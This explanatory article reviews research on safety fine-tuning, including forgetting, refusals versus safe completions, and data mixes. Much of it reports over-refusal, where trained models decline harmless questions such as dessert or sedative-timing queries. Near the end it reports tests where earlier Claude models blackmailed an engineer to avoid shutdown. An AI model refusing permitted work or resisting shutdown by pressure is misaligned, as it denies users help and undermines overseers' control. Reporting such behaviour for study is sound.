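The fine-tuning signal on the score of each word in a target reply is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that word. The signal is about ten times as strong for a word with a probability of 0.01 as for one with a probability of 0.9. A reply full of unexpected words therefore tends to change the model more, and those changes can damage unrelated abilities, a problem researchers call forgetting.

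Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of *N* words, or more exactly tokens, it is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*),

so a perplexity of 5 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between five equally likely words.

In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems with different versions of the answers. For the self-written version, the model produced many answers to each problem (for example, 32), and the researchers kept the correct ones. The table shows changes from the model's performance before training.

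| Answers used for training | Perplexity | Change on programming | Average change on other tasks | Preparation (GPU time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 4.83 | −2.2% | −34.7% | None |
| Reference answers, rephrased by the model | 1.69 | −9.6% | −5.3% | 37 minutes |
| Model's own correct answers | 1.16 | +1.6% | +3.1% | 16.8 hours |
| Reference answers, ignoring unexpected words | Not given | +3.2% | −0.2% | 4.5 minutes |

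In the last version, the model still received the reference answers as input but did not train on the 20–24% of words to which it gave the lowest probability. This worked about as well as training the model on its own answers, which suggests that predictable wording matters more than who wrote the reply.

The same trick could be risky for safety corrections. If the model treats wine as safe with sleeping pills, the words in a doctor's reply that warn of trouble breathing are probably among those it rates least likely, and ignoring them would remove the correction. A company could instead have the model rephrase the doctor's reply in its usual style, then have the doctor check that the warning is still there. This also calls for some caution, since rephrasing reduced forgetting in the table but also lowered performance on the task itself.

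In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on its own answers helps preserve its other abilities only if it wrote those answers recently. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then tested them on other tasks, including two sets of safety prompts. In one case, training on a larger model's answers raised instruction following by 25.2 percentage points but lowered the average score on the other tasks by 27.8 points. Reinforcement learning, which uses replies the model writes during training, raised instruction following by 18.4 points and lowered that average by only 3.4.

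Answers the model wrote before training began still caused severe forgetting. When the researchers had the model write new ones at the start of each pass through the data, it learned the task about as well as from the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. The severe forgetting in the first case seems to conflict with the results of Wu and colleagues, whose model did well when trained on answers written in advance. One possible reason is that they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and tends to limit forgetting by itself. Chen and colleagues also saw less forgetting at a lower learning rate, although the model then learned less.

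If it matters how recently a repair was generated, stored repairs lose some of their advantage as the model changes. A reply written by last year's version may differ from what the current model would write almost as much as a person's reply does. A company that kept the original conversation and the rule it broke could have the current model write a new repair before each round of training.

Another option is to keep the outside replies and guard against the model forgetting what it already learned. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing new training material with outputs from the unmodified model and some of that model's original training data. It presents this as established practice, not as a test of who should write safety corrections.

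FATE comes closer to such a test because it compares training on the model's own repairs with training on repairs from a stronger outside model. The version trained on the model's own repairs complied with 12.5% of harmful requests, against 17.2% for the version trained on outside repairs. But this advantage may come from reinforcement learning, because it is unclear from the description whether the outside-repair version included that stage. Without it, FATE also scored 17.2% and completed 36.1% of users' tasks, close to the outside-repair version's 34.4%. The test may also have been small, since nearly all the reported rates for harmful requests are multiples of 1/64. With 64 requests, the gap between the two versions would be three requests.

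### When the checker has the same blind spot

As with Shopify's judges, a second model may share the first one's errors. Written principles do not always prevent this. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gemma, a Google model, chose between replies according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model to Gemma's choices, with a weight for each of several named behaviours, and the weight for sycophancy was positive.

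Because each weight belonged to a named behaviour, the researchers could see the fault and fit another version in which undesirable behaviours could not receive a positive weight. The fault would not have been visible in an ordinary reward model. This fix works only for faults that someone has listed.

The checker also has to be capable enough to judge replies accurately. Mu and colleagues had models of four sizes judge simple statements about replies, such as whether a reply contained an apology. Average accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest, which was about the size of GPT-4. Today's small models are much better, but a company that picks a cheap checker for millions of replies should still test it on examples labelled by people.

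Giving the checker a source may help with factual mistakes. A model given the NHS leaflet would only have to detect that the reply contradicts it, and would not need prior information about the danger.

People have blind spots too, as the hotline and the evasive replies show. They may also tire, especially if they read distressing conversations all day, although neither Mu et al. nor Ung et al. measured fatigue. A model applies the same instructions to every reply, so its errors are more consistent. This makes them easier to fix once someone finds them, but it also means that a single error can affect the whole dataset.

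### Comparisons on the same prompts

No published study appears to have compared all four arrangements on the same flagged conversations. The closest comparison is by Mu and colleagues, who trained one model on ideal replies that annotators had chosen or written, and another on replies that a model had written and automated checks had approved. Both models were trained on the same prompts.

The researchers combined two results into an F1 score. If *a* is the share of replies without disallowed content and *b* is the share of acceptable requests that the model did not refuse, then

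F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

After supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on the annotators' replies scored 89.8 and the one trained on model-written replies scored 89.9, which is no measurable difference given standard errors of about 1. Both did better than a model trained with no safety examples, which scored 82.1.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The annotators could copy model drafts, so their set was partly model-written. The grader used many of the same checks that had selected the model-written replies, which may have favoured those replies. The two sets also differed slightly in which prompts were labelled harmful, because people labelled the prompts for one and software labelled them for the other.

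The two models did differ after reinforcement learning. In a human evaluation, the model trained with human data gave no unsafe replies but answered only 84.7% of acceptable requests. The one trained with automated rules gave safe replies 97.3% of the time and answered 97.0% of acceptable requests. By then the models also differed in their reward signals, so the difference in results can't be attributed to who wrote the ideal replies. The automated version needed people to label 518 replies, while the human version needed roughly 23,000 ratings.

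In a smaller comparison, Ung and colleagues showed crowdworkers two apologies for the same conversation, one written by a person and one by their trained chatbot, and asked which was more likely to keep things civil. The crowdworkers chose the chatbot's 58% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot had learned from human apologies, so this does not show that a model could have done as well without them.

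Both comparisons tested replies whose quality depends mainly on tone and on following a policy. The OpenAI prompts covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, where a rule can specify a short refusal or an empathetic one. For such cases, model-written replies with automated checks seem a reasonable default, with people writing the rules and auditing a sample. Neither comparison tested replies that depend on medical facts, such as a corrected answer about sleeping pills. The case is stronger there for having a clinician write or at least approve the reply, particularly if the model made the original mistake because it didn't know the facts.

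## What the replacement reply should say: refusal, safe completion or corrected answer

Whoever writes the replacement reply has to decide whether to decline the request, help in part or answer in full. For the question about sleeping pills and wine, the options might read as follows.

| Type | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Refusal | I can't advise on taking sleeping pills with alcohol. Please ask a doctor or pharmacist. |
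| Safe completion | Please don't combine them. Together they can slow your breathing and make you very hard to wake. I can't suggest an amount. If you've already taken any, call a poison helpline or an ambulance now. If you're thinking of harming yourself, a crisis line can help straight away. |
| Corrected answer | None tonight. Wine can strengthen the pill's effects, cause breathing problems and make you very hard to wake. Wait for a night when you haven't been drinking, and then take only your prescribed dose. Have you taken any already? If so, call a poison helpline or an ambulance now. |

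The refusal contains neither dangerous advice nor medical information. Training on it makes the model less likely to give a number when someone asks this question. But it does not correct the mistake about wine, which the model could repeat when another user asks whether a pill still works after drinking at dinner. It may also teach the model to decline harmless questions about sleeping pills.

The safe completion teaches the model to explain the danger and withhold the dose. The corrected answer teaches it to say that the right dose after drinking is zero and to ask what the user has already taken. The corrected answer seems best here, perhaps with the crisis line added, because "none" gives a suicidal user nothing to misuse. If the user instead asked how many pills it takes to kill someone, a full answer would be harmful, and the reply should withhold the number.

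### Canned replies and rewriting in context

Early replacement replies had much less content. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) introduced "baked-in" safety. They ran a safety classifier over a chatbot's training conversations. If the classifier flagged the target reply or the message before it, they replaced the reply and kept the rest of the conversation. Deleting such conversations would have left the chatbot with no examples of how to respond to hostile messages, and chatbots of the time often copied the user's language.

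The team tried two replacements: a canned message that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say," and a change of subject to a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087. The researchers tested a model retrained on the second replacement in 180 conversations where crowdworkers had tried to provoke a chatbot. It replied safely 75.6% of the time, compared with 55.0% for the original model. Using the same kind of classifier as a separate filter during the conversation raised the figure to 87.2%, so retraining gave about two thirds of the filter's improvement.

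Crowdworkers also compared each retrained chatbot with the original and chose which they would rather talk to for a long time. Only 40% preferred the one with the canned message over the original. For the one that changed the subject, 46% did, and that difference from an even split could be due to chance.

The subject changes were not always necessary. On Reddit threads, the retrained chatbot changed the subject in 66.1% of its replies, although a safety classifier flagged only 16.5% of the human replies in those threads. It almost never changed the subject in ordinary conversations with crowdworkers. Changing the subject may be a reasonable answer to an insult, but a user who has mixed pills and wine needs a warning.

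In *SAFECONV*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) argued for replies that fit the conversation. They had annotators label 160,000 exchanges from Chinese social media and write safe alternatives for the 26,847 unsafe replies. In one example, a user plans to punch Bill for eating a doughnut, and the chatbot calls the user a fool for going to war over something so trivial. The safe alternative calls the user impulsive instead and keeps the advice to let it go, whereas a canned reply would change the subject by offering to talk about cats.

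The researchers support their case against canned replies with such examples, not with a test of the two approaches against each other. They trained a model to rewrite unsafe replies from four chatbots. A safety classifier flagged 60–68% fewer replies after rewriting, and 80–86% fewer when the model had also been trained with reinforcement learning. Annotators found the rewrites from before reinforcement learning about as fluent and coherent as the originals but slightly less informative (2.75 against 2.85 out of 5). A version that could not see the user's message left 21–59% more unsafe replies, which supports the argument for using context.

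Some rewrites removed an insulting word but left the rest of the insult. An edit this small could also fail on the pill question, because deleting the number of pills would still leave the claim that a glass or two of wine makes little difference.

### OpenAI's safe-completion training

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI stopped training models mainly on when to refuse and began training them on what a safe reply contains. Its opening example uses two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full instructions in reply to the neutral prompt and refused the more suspicious one, although the instructions were equally dangerous in both cases. GPT-5, trained with the new method, withheld them even for the neutral prompt and instead offered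 safety standards and a checklist of questions for suppliers.

The method first uses supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt together with the written safety policy for that subject, and records the model's reasoning and reply. A judge model removes unsafe replies. OpenAI then trains on the original prompt without the policy text, so the model has to learn to apply the policy without seeing it. An earlier version of this procedure taught models to comply or refuse. The new one has three modes:

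- a direct answer to a harmless request;
- a safe completion, with general guidance but no operational detail, for a restricted subject;
- a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives, if even partial help would be unsafe.

In one training example, a user asks about paying for gum and walking out with earbuds in a bag. The target reply declines to help with theft, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

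Reinforcement learning then refines the behaviour. One reward model scores a reply's safety, *s*, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. Another scores its helpfulness, *h*, also from 0 to 1. The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

A reply can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives. Suppose dangerous instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general guidance scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the guidance.

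The formula does not always give the safest reply the highest score. An answer with a helpfulness score of 1 and a safety score of 0.7 would score 0.7 overall, more than the fully compliant guidance. Minor violations can therefore raise a reply's score if they make it much more useful, unless the safety model scores them strictly.

### Comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training, that were meant to be otherwise identical. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, although those models differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four replies to each. A model sorted the prompts by apparent intent, and other automated graders scored the replies. The table shows the results.

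| Prompts | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness of safe replies, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use (legitimate or harmful) | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of over 1 point on a scale of 1 to 4 | 10 points higher |

Part of the large gain on malicious prompts comes from the scoring scale, which by definition gives a bare refusal a 1 but can give a 3 to a refusal that offers helpful alternatives. The gain shows that the model learned to write fuller refusals, but not that people with harmful aims found them useful.

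OpenAI also had reviewers compare replies to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour, without showing them its policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful in 30%. This is probably the best evidence for the method, because neither OpenAI's policy nor its automated graders determined the result.

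When the safe-completion models produced unsafe replies, these tended to be less harmful. A grader rated each unsafe reply on a four-level scale that combined the severity and likelihood of harm, and the share rated moderate or high fell for all three kinds of prompt. That share could also fall if a model produced many more mild failures and just as many serious ones. But the human reviewers, who looked at safe and unsafe replies together, judged a third fewer replies clearly unsafe in the controlled comparison, and half as many for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3.

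Yuan and colleagues studied biology separately because the same question can come from a student or from someone planning a weapon, and the danger depends heavily on how detailed the answer is. They used 620 prompts, including harmless ones that sounded risky. In the controlled pair, safety was the same and helpfulness rose by about half a point. Among the unsafe replies from GPT-5 Thinking, 14.7% posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3, though some of this drop may come from other differences between the two models.

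### The case for plain refusals

A plain refusal is easy to recognise. Software can look for phrases such as "I can't help with that", and a reviewer can confirm without knowing any chemistry that the reply contains no recipe. Checking a safe completion requires a judge who can tell general information from the missing step in a dangerous procedure. Teaching a model to refuse also takes relatively few examples. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which cites earlier work, refusals in about 5% of the training examples are often enough to make a model respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

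Refusals also give an attacker little to work with. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) notes that a partial refusal can still reveal mechanisms, examples or some of the steps, so it is not the same as a safe reply. There is a hint of this problem in OpenAI's controlled comparison, where safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe.

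OpenAI still uses refusals when the user's harmful intent is clear. Under its revised policy, the model can describe car thieves' methods in general terms, but it should courteously decline if a user says they want to blow up a building, even if they ask only for general information. The same rule would suit a request for help slipping a sedative into someone's drink.

These advantages depend on the model recognising which requests to refuse. As the fireworks example shows, a model that has learned only to comply or refuse can give the whole answer when it misreads a request.

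### The case for safe completions

A safe completion serves honest users better than a flat refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate replies to questions while imagining that they had a harmless or malicious motive. Partial compliance, which gave general information but no actionable detail, lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that included an explanation and replies that offered related information fell in between. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites other studies in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative replies.

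However, user approval is not evidence of safety. Participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues liked full compliance best, even when they were playing someone with a malicious motive. The partially compliant replies were also deliberately vague and didn't mention that anything was missing, whereas GPT-5's reply to the fireworks prompt stated what was being withheld. This openness matters for medical questions because a user who doesn't know that an answer is incomplete may act on it.

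A company that wants more safe completions may also have to retrain its reward model. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models and a language model acting as a judge. These often ranked partial compliance lowest among the alternatives to full compliance, and several ranked a flat refusal first if the user's motive was malicious. If a company fine-tuned a chatbot on safe completions and then used such a reward model in reinforcement learning, the chatbot could learn to refuse again. Meta had a similar problem with a reward model that favoured English replies to Hindi prompts.

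Other groups have also moved towards constructive replies. Yuan and colleagues point to Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which describes preferring replies that follow the policy and are more helpful. *Oyster-I* (2025) trains models to guide vulnerable users towards safe outcomes, on the grounds that some risks come from people seeking help rather than from attackers. The user with the sleeping pills could be seeking help. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of training research on explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method works while the model is replying. It keeps the decision to refuse but steers the wording towards an explanation and something else the user could do.

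For malicious requests, then, a short refusal with a reason seems the better target, and for ambiguous ones a safe completion.

### How refusals attach to surface words

Suppose a company collects 30 flagged requests for help putting a sedative in someone's drink and trains the model to refuse all of them. The model could learn to refuse requests to drug people, but it could also learn to refuse whenever "sedative" and "drink" appear together, because that rule fits all 30 examples equally well. In that case, it would also refuse a user who asked how long to wait after a drink before taking a prescribed sedative.

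*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing the harm from harmful training prompts while keeping the rest. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to access the cabinet legally. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After training only on the harmful prompts paired with refusals, it refused all of the harmless versions.

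The wording of the refusal also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split refusals into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of the harm. They trained copies of a model on 256 safety examples in different formats, along with 1,024 ordinary instructions. The test prompts included harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon.

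| Training reply | Harmless questions answered, XSTest | Harmless questions answered, OKTest | Harmful requests answered, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 44% | 2% |
| Explanation, then stock refusal | 60% | 54% | 4% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 60% | 6% |
| Explanation only, naming the requested act | 80% | 72% | 5% |

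Leaving out the stock sentence greatly reduced false refusals but slightly increased compliance on this set of harmful requests. On a second set, and on average across four tests with jailbreak-style prompts, training on explanations alone was about as safe as training on the full refusal.

Kim and Kim then added the stock sentence only to training examples that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88% without any stock refusals. Its results for four other words changed much less, except for "money". The model answered fewer questions about money whichever word the researchers chose, so the effect was not always specific to the chosen word. With 50 questions per word, some of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

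When every safety reply began with "Thank you for asking!", followed by an explanation, the model answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 71% for explanations alone. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised the share answered from 39% to 55%, still well below 71%. Writers of replacement replies should therefore avoid starting every safety reply the same way, whether or not it refuses.

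### Matched harmless prompts

A company can also add harmless prompts that share the wording of the harmful ones, with ordinary answers as their targets. If it added 30 questions about the safe use of sedatives to the 30 requests to drug a drink, the shared words would predict a refusal only half the time. As with Shopify's conflicting labels, a model that relied on those words could do no better than chance, and to improve it would have to use the difference between the requests.

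Xue and colleagues added either 248 matched prompts of this kind or about 22,000 generic instructions to the same harmful prompts and refusals, then compared the results. The table gives refusal rates on harmless requests, then the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse.

| Test | Before training | With generic prompts | With matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: general requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
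| Harmless: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless: sound dangerous (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful: SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Harmful: HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The matched prompts prevented many false refusals. Refusals still remained above their pre-training level on every harmless test in the table, although the paper's text overstates the result by saying they fell below it. The generic version also looks unusually poor, since few models refuse nearly all school mathematics problems, and a better-tuned one might have narrowed the gap. But similarity did matter, as refusals on Koala rose from 21% to between 55% and 60% when the researchers made the harmless prompts less like the harmful ones.

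The added compliance with harmful requests is harder to interpret because Xue and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained certain phrases, such as "Sorry, I cannot". A reply that explained the danger without those phrases would have counted as a successful attack.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, with role-play or hypothetical framing. The model writes four replies to each prompt, and if at least one is not a refusal, it becomes the training target. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and 91% of prompts produced a training target. The model refused the other 9% all four times, though this would have happened for only about 0.1% of prompts if refusals had been independent. The method therefore discards the prompts that the model refuses most consistently, which are the prompts that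 most need a new answer from another source.

A company with a flagging system already has another source of matched prompts in its false alarms, which resemble real failures. Triage normally discards them, but many would make good training examples, with the chatbot's original reply as the target, once a reviewer had confirmed that the reply was sound.

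## What happens when the new examples are added to training

Once a company has its replacement replies, it must decide how many to add and at which stage of training. Researchers have tested both choices by training copies of a model on different data and comparing the results. Most of these experiments use small open-weight models and prompts written for research, so the exact numbers may not apply to a large commercial model trained on flagged conversations.

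### How many examples a fix needs

Meta reported an early test in *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on a family of open-weight models. It trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 examples of helpful replies, adding anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. Average safety scores rose with the amount of safety data, while average helpfulness stayed level. Meta scored the replies with its own reward models, which provide weaker evidence than human ratings would.

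False refusals also rose. The model trained on all the safety data wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts chosen because they looked dangerous. When asked about a dessert called "sex in a pan", the model trained without safety data described it as a Thai dish, while the model trained on all the safety data warned against sexual activity with a pan.

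Far fewer examples can be enough. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions. Without the safety examples, a 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe replies to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked. Adding 500 to 1,000 made its replies much less harmful, with no loss on general tests. With 2,000, more than half of its replies to 50 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions were over-cautious. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) notes that this training data had no examples aimed at preventing over-refusal.

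The balance with ordinary examples matters as well as the count. Xue and colleagues write the quantity that fine-tuning minimises as

*α* × (total loss on harmful prompts) + (1 − *α*) × (total loss on harmless prompts),

where the loss measures how improbable the model finds the target replies and *α* sets the weight on safety. Because each part is a total, adding refusals increases their influence even if *α* stays the same.

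*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes over-refusal nearly doubling after the developers raised the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 without adding general data. The share of general data in the training mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Restoring that share fixed most of the over-refusal, but the model still refused some questions about helping a friend in crisis until the developers added more examples of that kind. These checks used only 34 over-refusal prompts.

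The right share of safety data also depends on the model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter ones to reach similar safety. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that safety gains shrink and over-refusal rises as safety examples accumulate, and that small, selected sets give better results.

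Adding more examples does not make up for poorly written ones. Kim and Kim increased their safety set from 256 examples to 2,048, and at every size, training on explanations caused fewer false refusals than training on stock refusals. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), false refusals fell steadily as a larger share of the safety examples included some reflection before the refusal, and safety was unaffected. A company with a few hundred confirmed failures therefore probably has enough refusals to start with, and would gain more from better explanations and matched harmless prompts.

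### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, first fine-tuned open-weight models on refusals, answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and general instructions, in many languages. They then applied direct preference optimization to pairs of the fine-tuned model's own replies. Each cell in the table below gives the result before training, after fine-tuning and after preference training.

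| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | School mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

Fine-tuning produced most of the safety gain and all of the drop in math performance. Preference training then reversed much of the over-refusal but recovered little of the lost math performance. The true over-refusal rates may be lower than measured, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Preference training always came second, so the experiment does not show what effect it would have alone.

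*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) offers uncertain support for the same division of labour in Hausa, a West African language. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 3,000 human-corrected examples, and its false refusals rose from 9.6% to 40.5%. Preference training then brought them down to 11.0%. The researchers interpret this as teaching the model when to refuse, but preference training may simply have undone the fine-tuning, since the final model also matched the original almost exactly on helpfulness and on the poor fluency of its refusals.

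Adding 7,000 uncorrected machine translations cut the fine-tuned model's false refusals from 40.5% to 24.5%, but made no difference after preference training. Lemofouet and colleagues explain that the added pairs contrasted two safe replies, so they contained little information about the boundary between safe and unsafe replies.

Who wrote the preferred reply matters at this stage too. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes training on pairs in which the preferred reply was a human-written refusal. The model then refused too much and lost other abilities. Using refusals that the model itself wrote after an added instruction avoided both problems. This result, for safety refusals, agrees with the earlier evidence that unexpected wording causes forgetting.

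### Reward models and principles

Fewer experiments add flagged cases to a reward model's training data. A reward model can pass its errors on to the chatbot trained with it, as Meta's version 12 showed, and it may misjudge the failures a company wants to fix.

In fictional tests, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic generated similar scenarios and tried to select good transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning. This worked worse than selecting them with a prompted judge, and the team believes the preference model was itself poorly calibrated on such situations.

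Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts that the judge had selected for good behaviour reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The team then generated new transcripts with an added instruction that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instruction before training. Fine-tuning on these transcripts reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The model behaved well in both sets, but it gave its reasons more often in the second.

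Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Another approach trains a model to reason from whatever principles appear in its prompt. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) reports fewer serious violations of principles that the model had not seen in training. The model's overall refusal rate hardly changed, but when it refused, it more often cited a principle and offered alternatives. A company using this approach could add a rule about sedatives and alcohol to the prompt on the day it found the failure, and remove it just as quickly if it caused false refusals.

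Changes to the model itself take longer. Kutasov's team found supervised fine-tuning quicker to experiment with than reinforcement learning, and Meta used preference pairs for urgent fixes. A new reward model affects the chatbot only after another round of reinforcement learning. No published experiment appears to have tested all of these methods on the same corrections.

### When later training undoes a fix

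Ordinary preference training can remove some of the refusals that a model learned in fine-tuning. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), training on general human preferences lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 9.1 percentage points overall and by 15.5 points on one test. The rate fell less, by 6.8 points overall, for a model trained on safety-related text near the end of pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text).

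Harmful training data does far more damage. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning reduced the probability that five models would begin a reply with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. A defence applied during training recovered 63–83% of the loss.

Harmless-looking data can weaken safety too. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes this happening when training examples answer requests that the model would have tended to refuse before. A company that repairs over-refusals has to train on roughly this kind of example, so after correcting refusals of the knife-sharpening question, it should check that the model still refuses requests for help with an attack.

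The Claude results are more encouraging, because the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning and the models continued to improve. But that reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so the result is weaker evidence that the benefits would survive training for an unrelated purpose.

### How far a fix spreads

Failures that nobody flagged are missing from the training data, so the company has to hope that fixes for flagged failures carry over to them. In the invented example, the detector caught 800 of 1,000 failures. Suppose training removes 90% of failures of the kinds the detector catches. Then 100 failures remain if the fix carries over fully to the other kinds, and 280 remain if it doesn't carry over at all. Flagged failures fall from 800 to 80 in both cases, so the company could not tell from its own monitoring which had happened.

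There is good evidence that refusals can spread widely. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) started with two models whose refusals other developers had disabled. They trained copies on preference pairs in English only or in 12 European languages, then tested each copy in all 12. The table shows how often the models gave harmful replies in the six lower-resource languages.

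| Training pairs | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| All 12 languages | 6.0% | 0.8% |

English examples alone removed most of the failures in languages they did not cover. But the larger model still gave harmful replies to 19.8% of the Slovenian prompts and 13.5% of the Slovak ones. The multilingual set was 12 times as large as the English one, which may explain part of its advantage in the larger model. Both models had learned to refuse before the developers disabled this behaviour, so the training may have restored an old ability more easily than it could have taught a new one.

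Neuwinger and colleagues found similar transfer in models whose refusals had not been removed. Safety improved almost as much in languages that were not in the training data as in languages that were.

Training a model to refuse one type of harmful request may also make it refuse others, because models process different types of harm in partly the same way. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes using examples from one category of harm to identify parts of a model, removing those parts, and then testing the model on another category. The results suggest that the categories share a mechanism. In *SafeSwitch* (2025), a refusal component trained on either of two collections of harmful requests also made the model safer on requests unlike those in the component's training data. The more varied collection worked better, and the two together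 worked best.

Other experiments found narrower effects. Bianchi's team trained models on the same harmful requests, worded either as questions or as instructions. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), a model trained only on high-resource languages still gave harmful replies to 5.9% of prompts on one multilingual test and 23.4% on another. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) may help explain the mixed results, since it describes both a general harm signal and signals specific to each category of harm.

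Longer conversations are another weak point. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested Japanese models on medical safety, and their median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) likewise found that safe first replies did not guarantee safe later ones. Both studies tested finished models, so they do not show how far a particular correction would have spread, but they suggest that one-message examples are a poor substitute for whole conversations, such as one in which a user mentions sleep apnoea only near the end.

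The Claude experiments tested more directly whether a fix carries over to other situations. Training on scenarios close to the blackmail test reduced misbehaviour on that test but did not improve results in broader audits. The team then tried conversations in which a user, not the model, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour to the same low rate as about 85 million tokens of the similar scenarios, and the resulting model also did better in a broad audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

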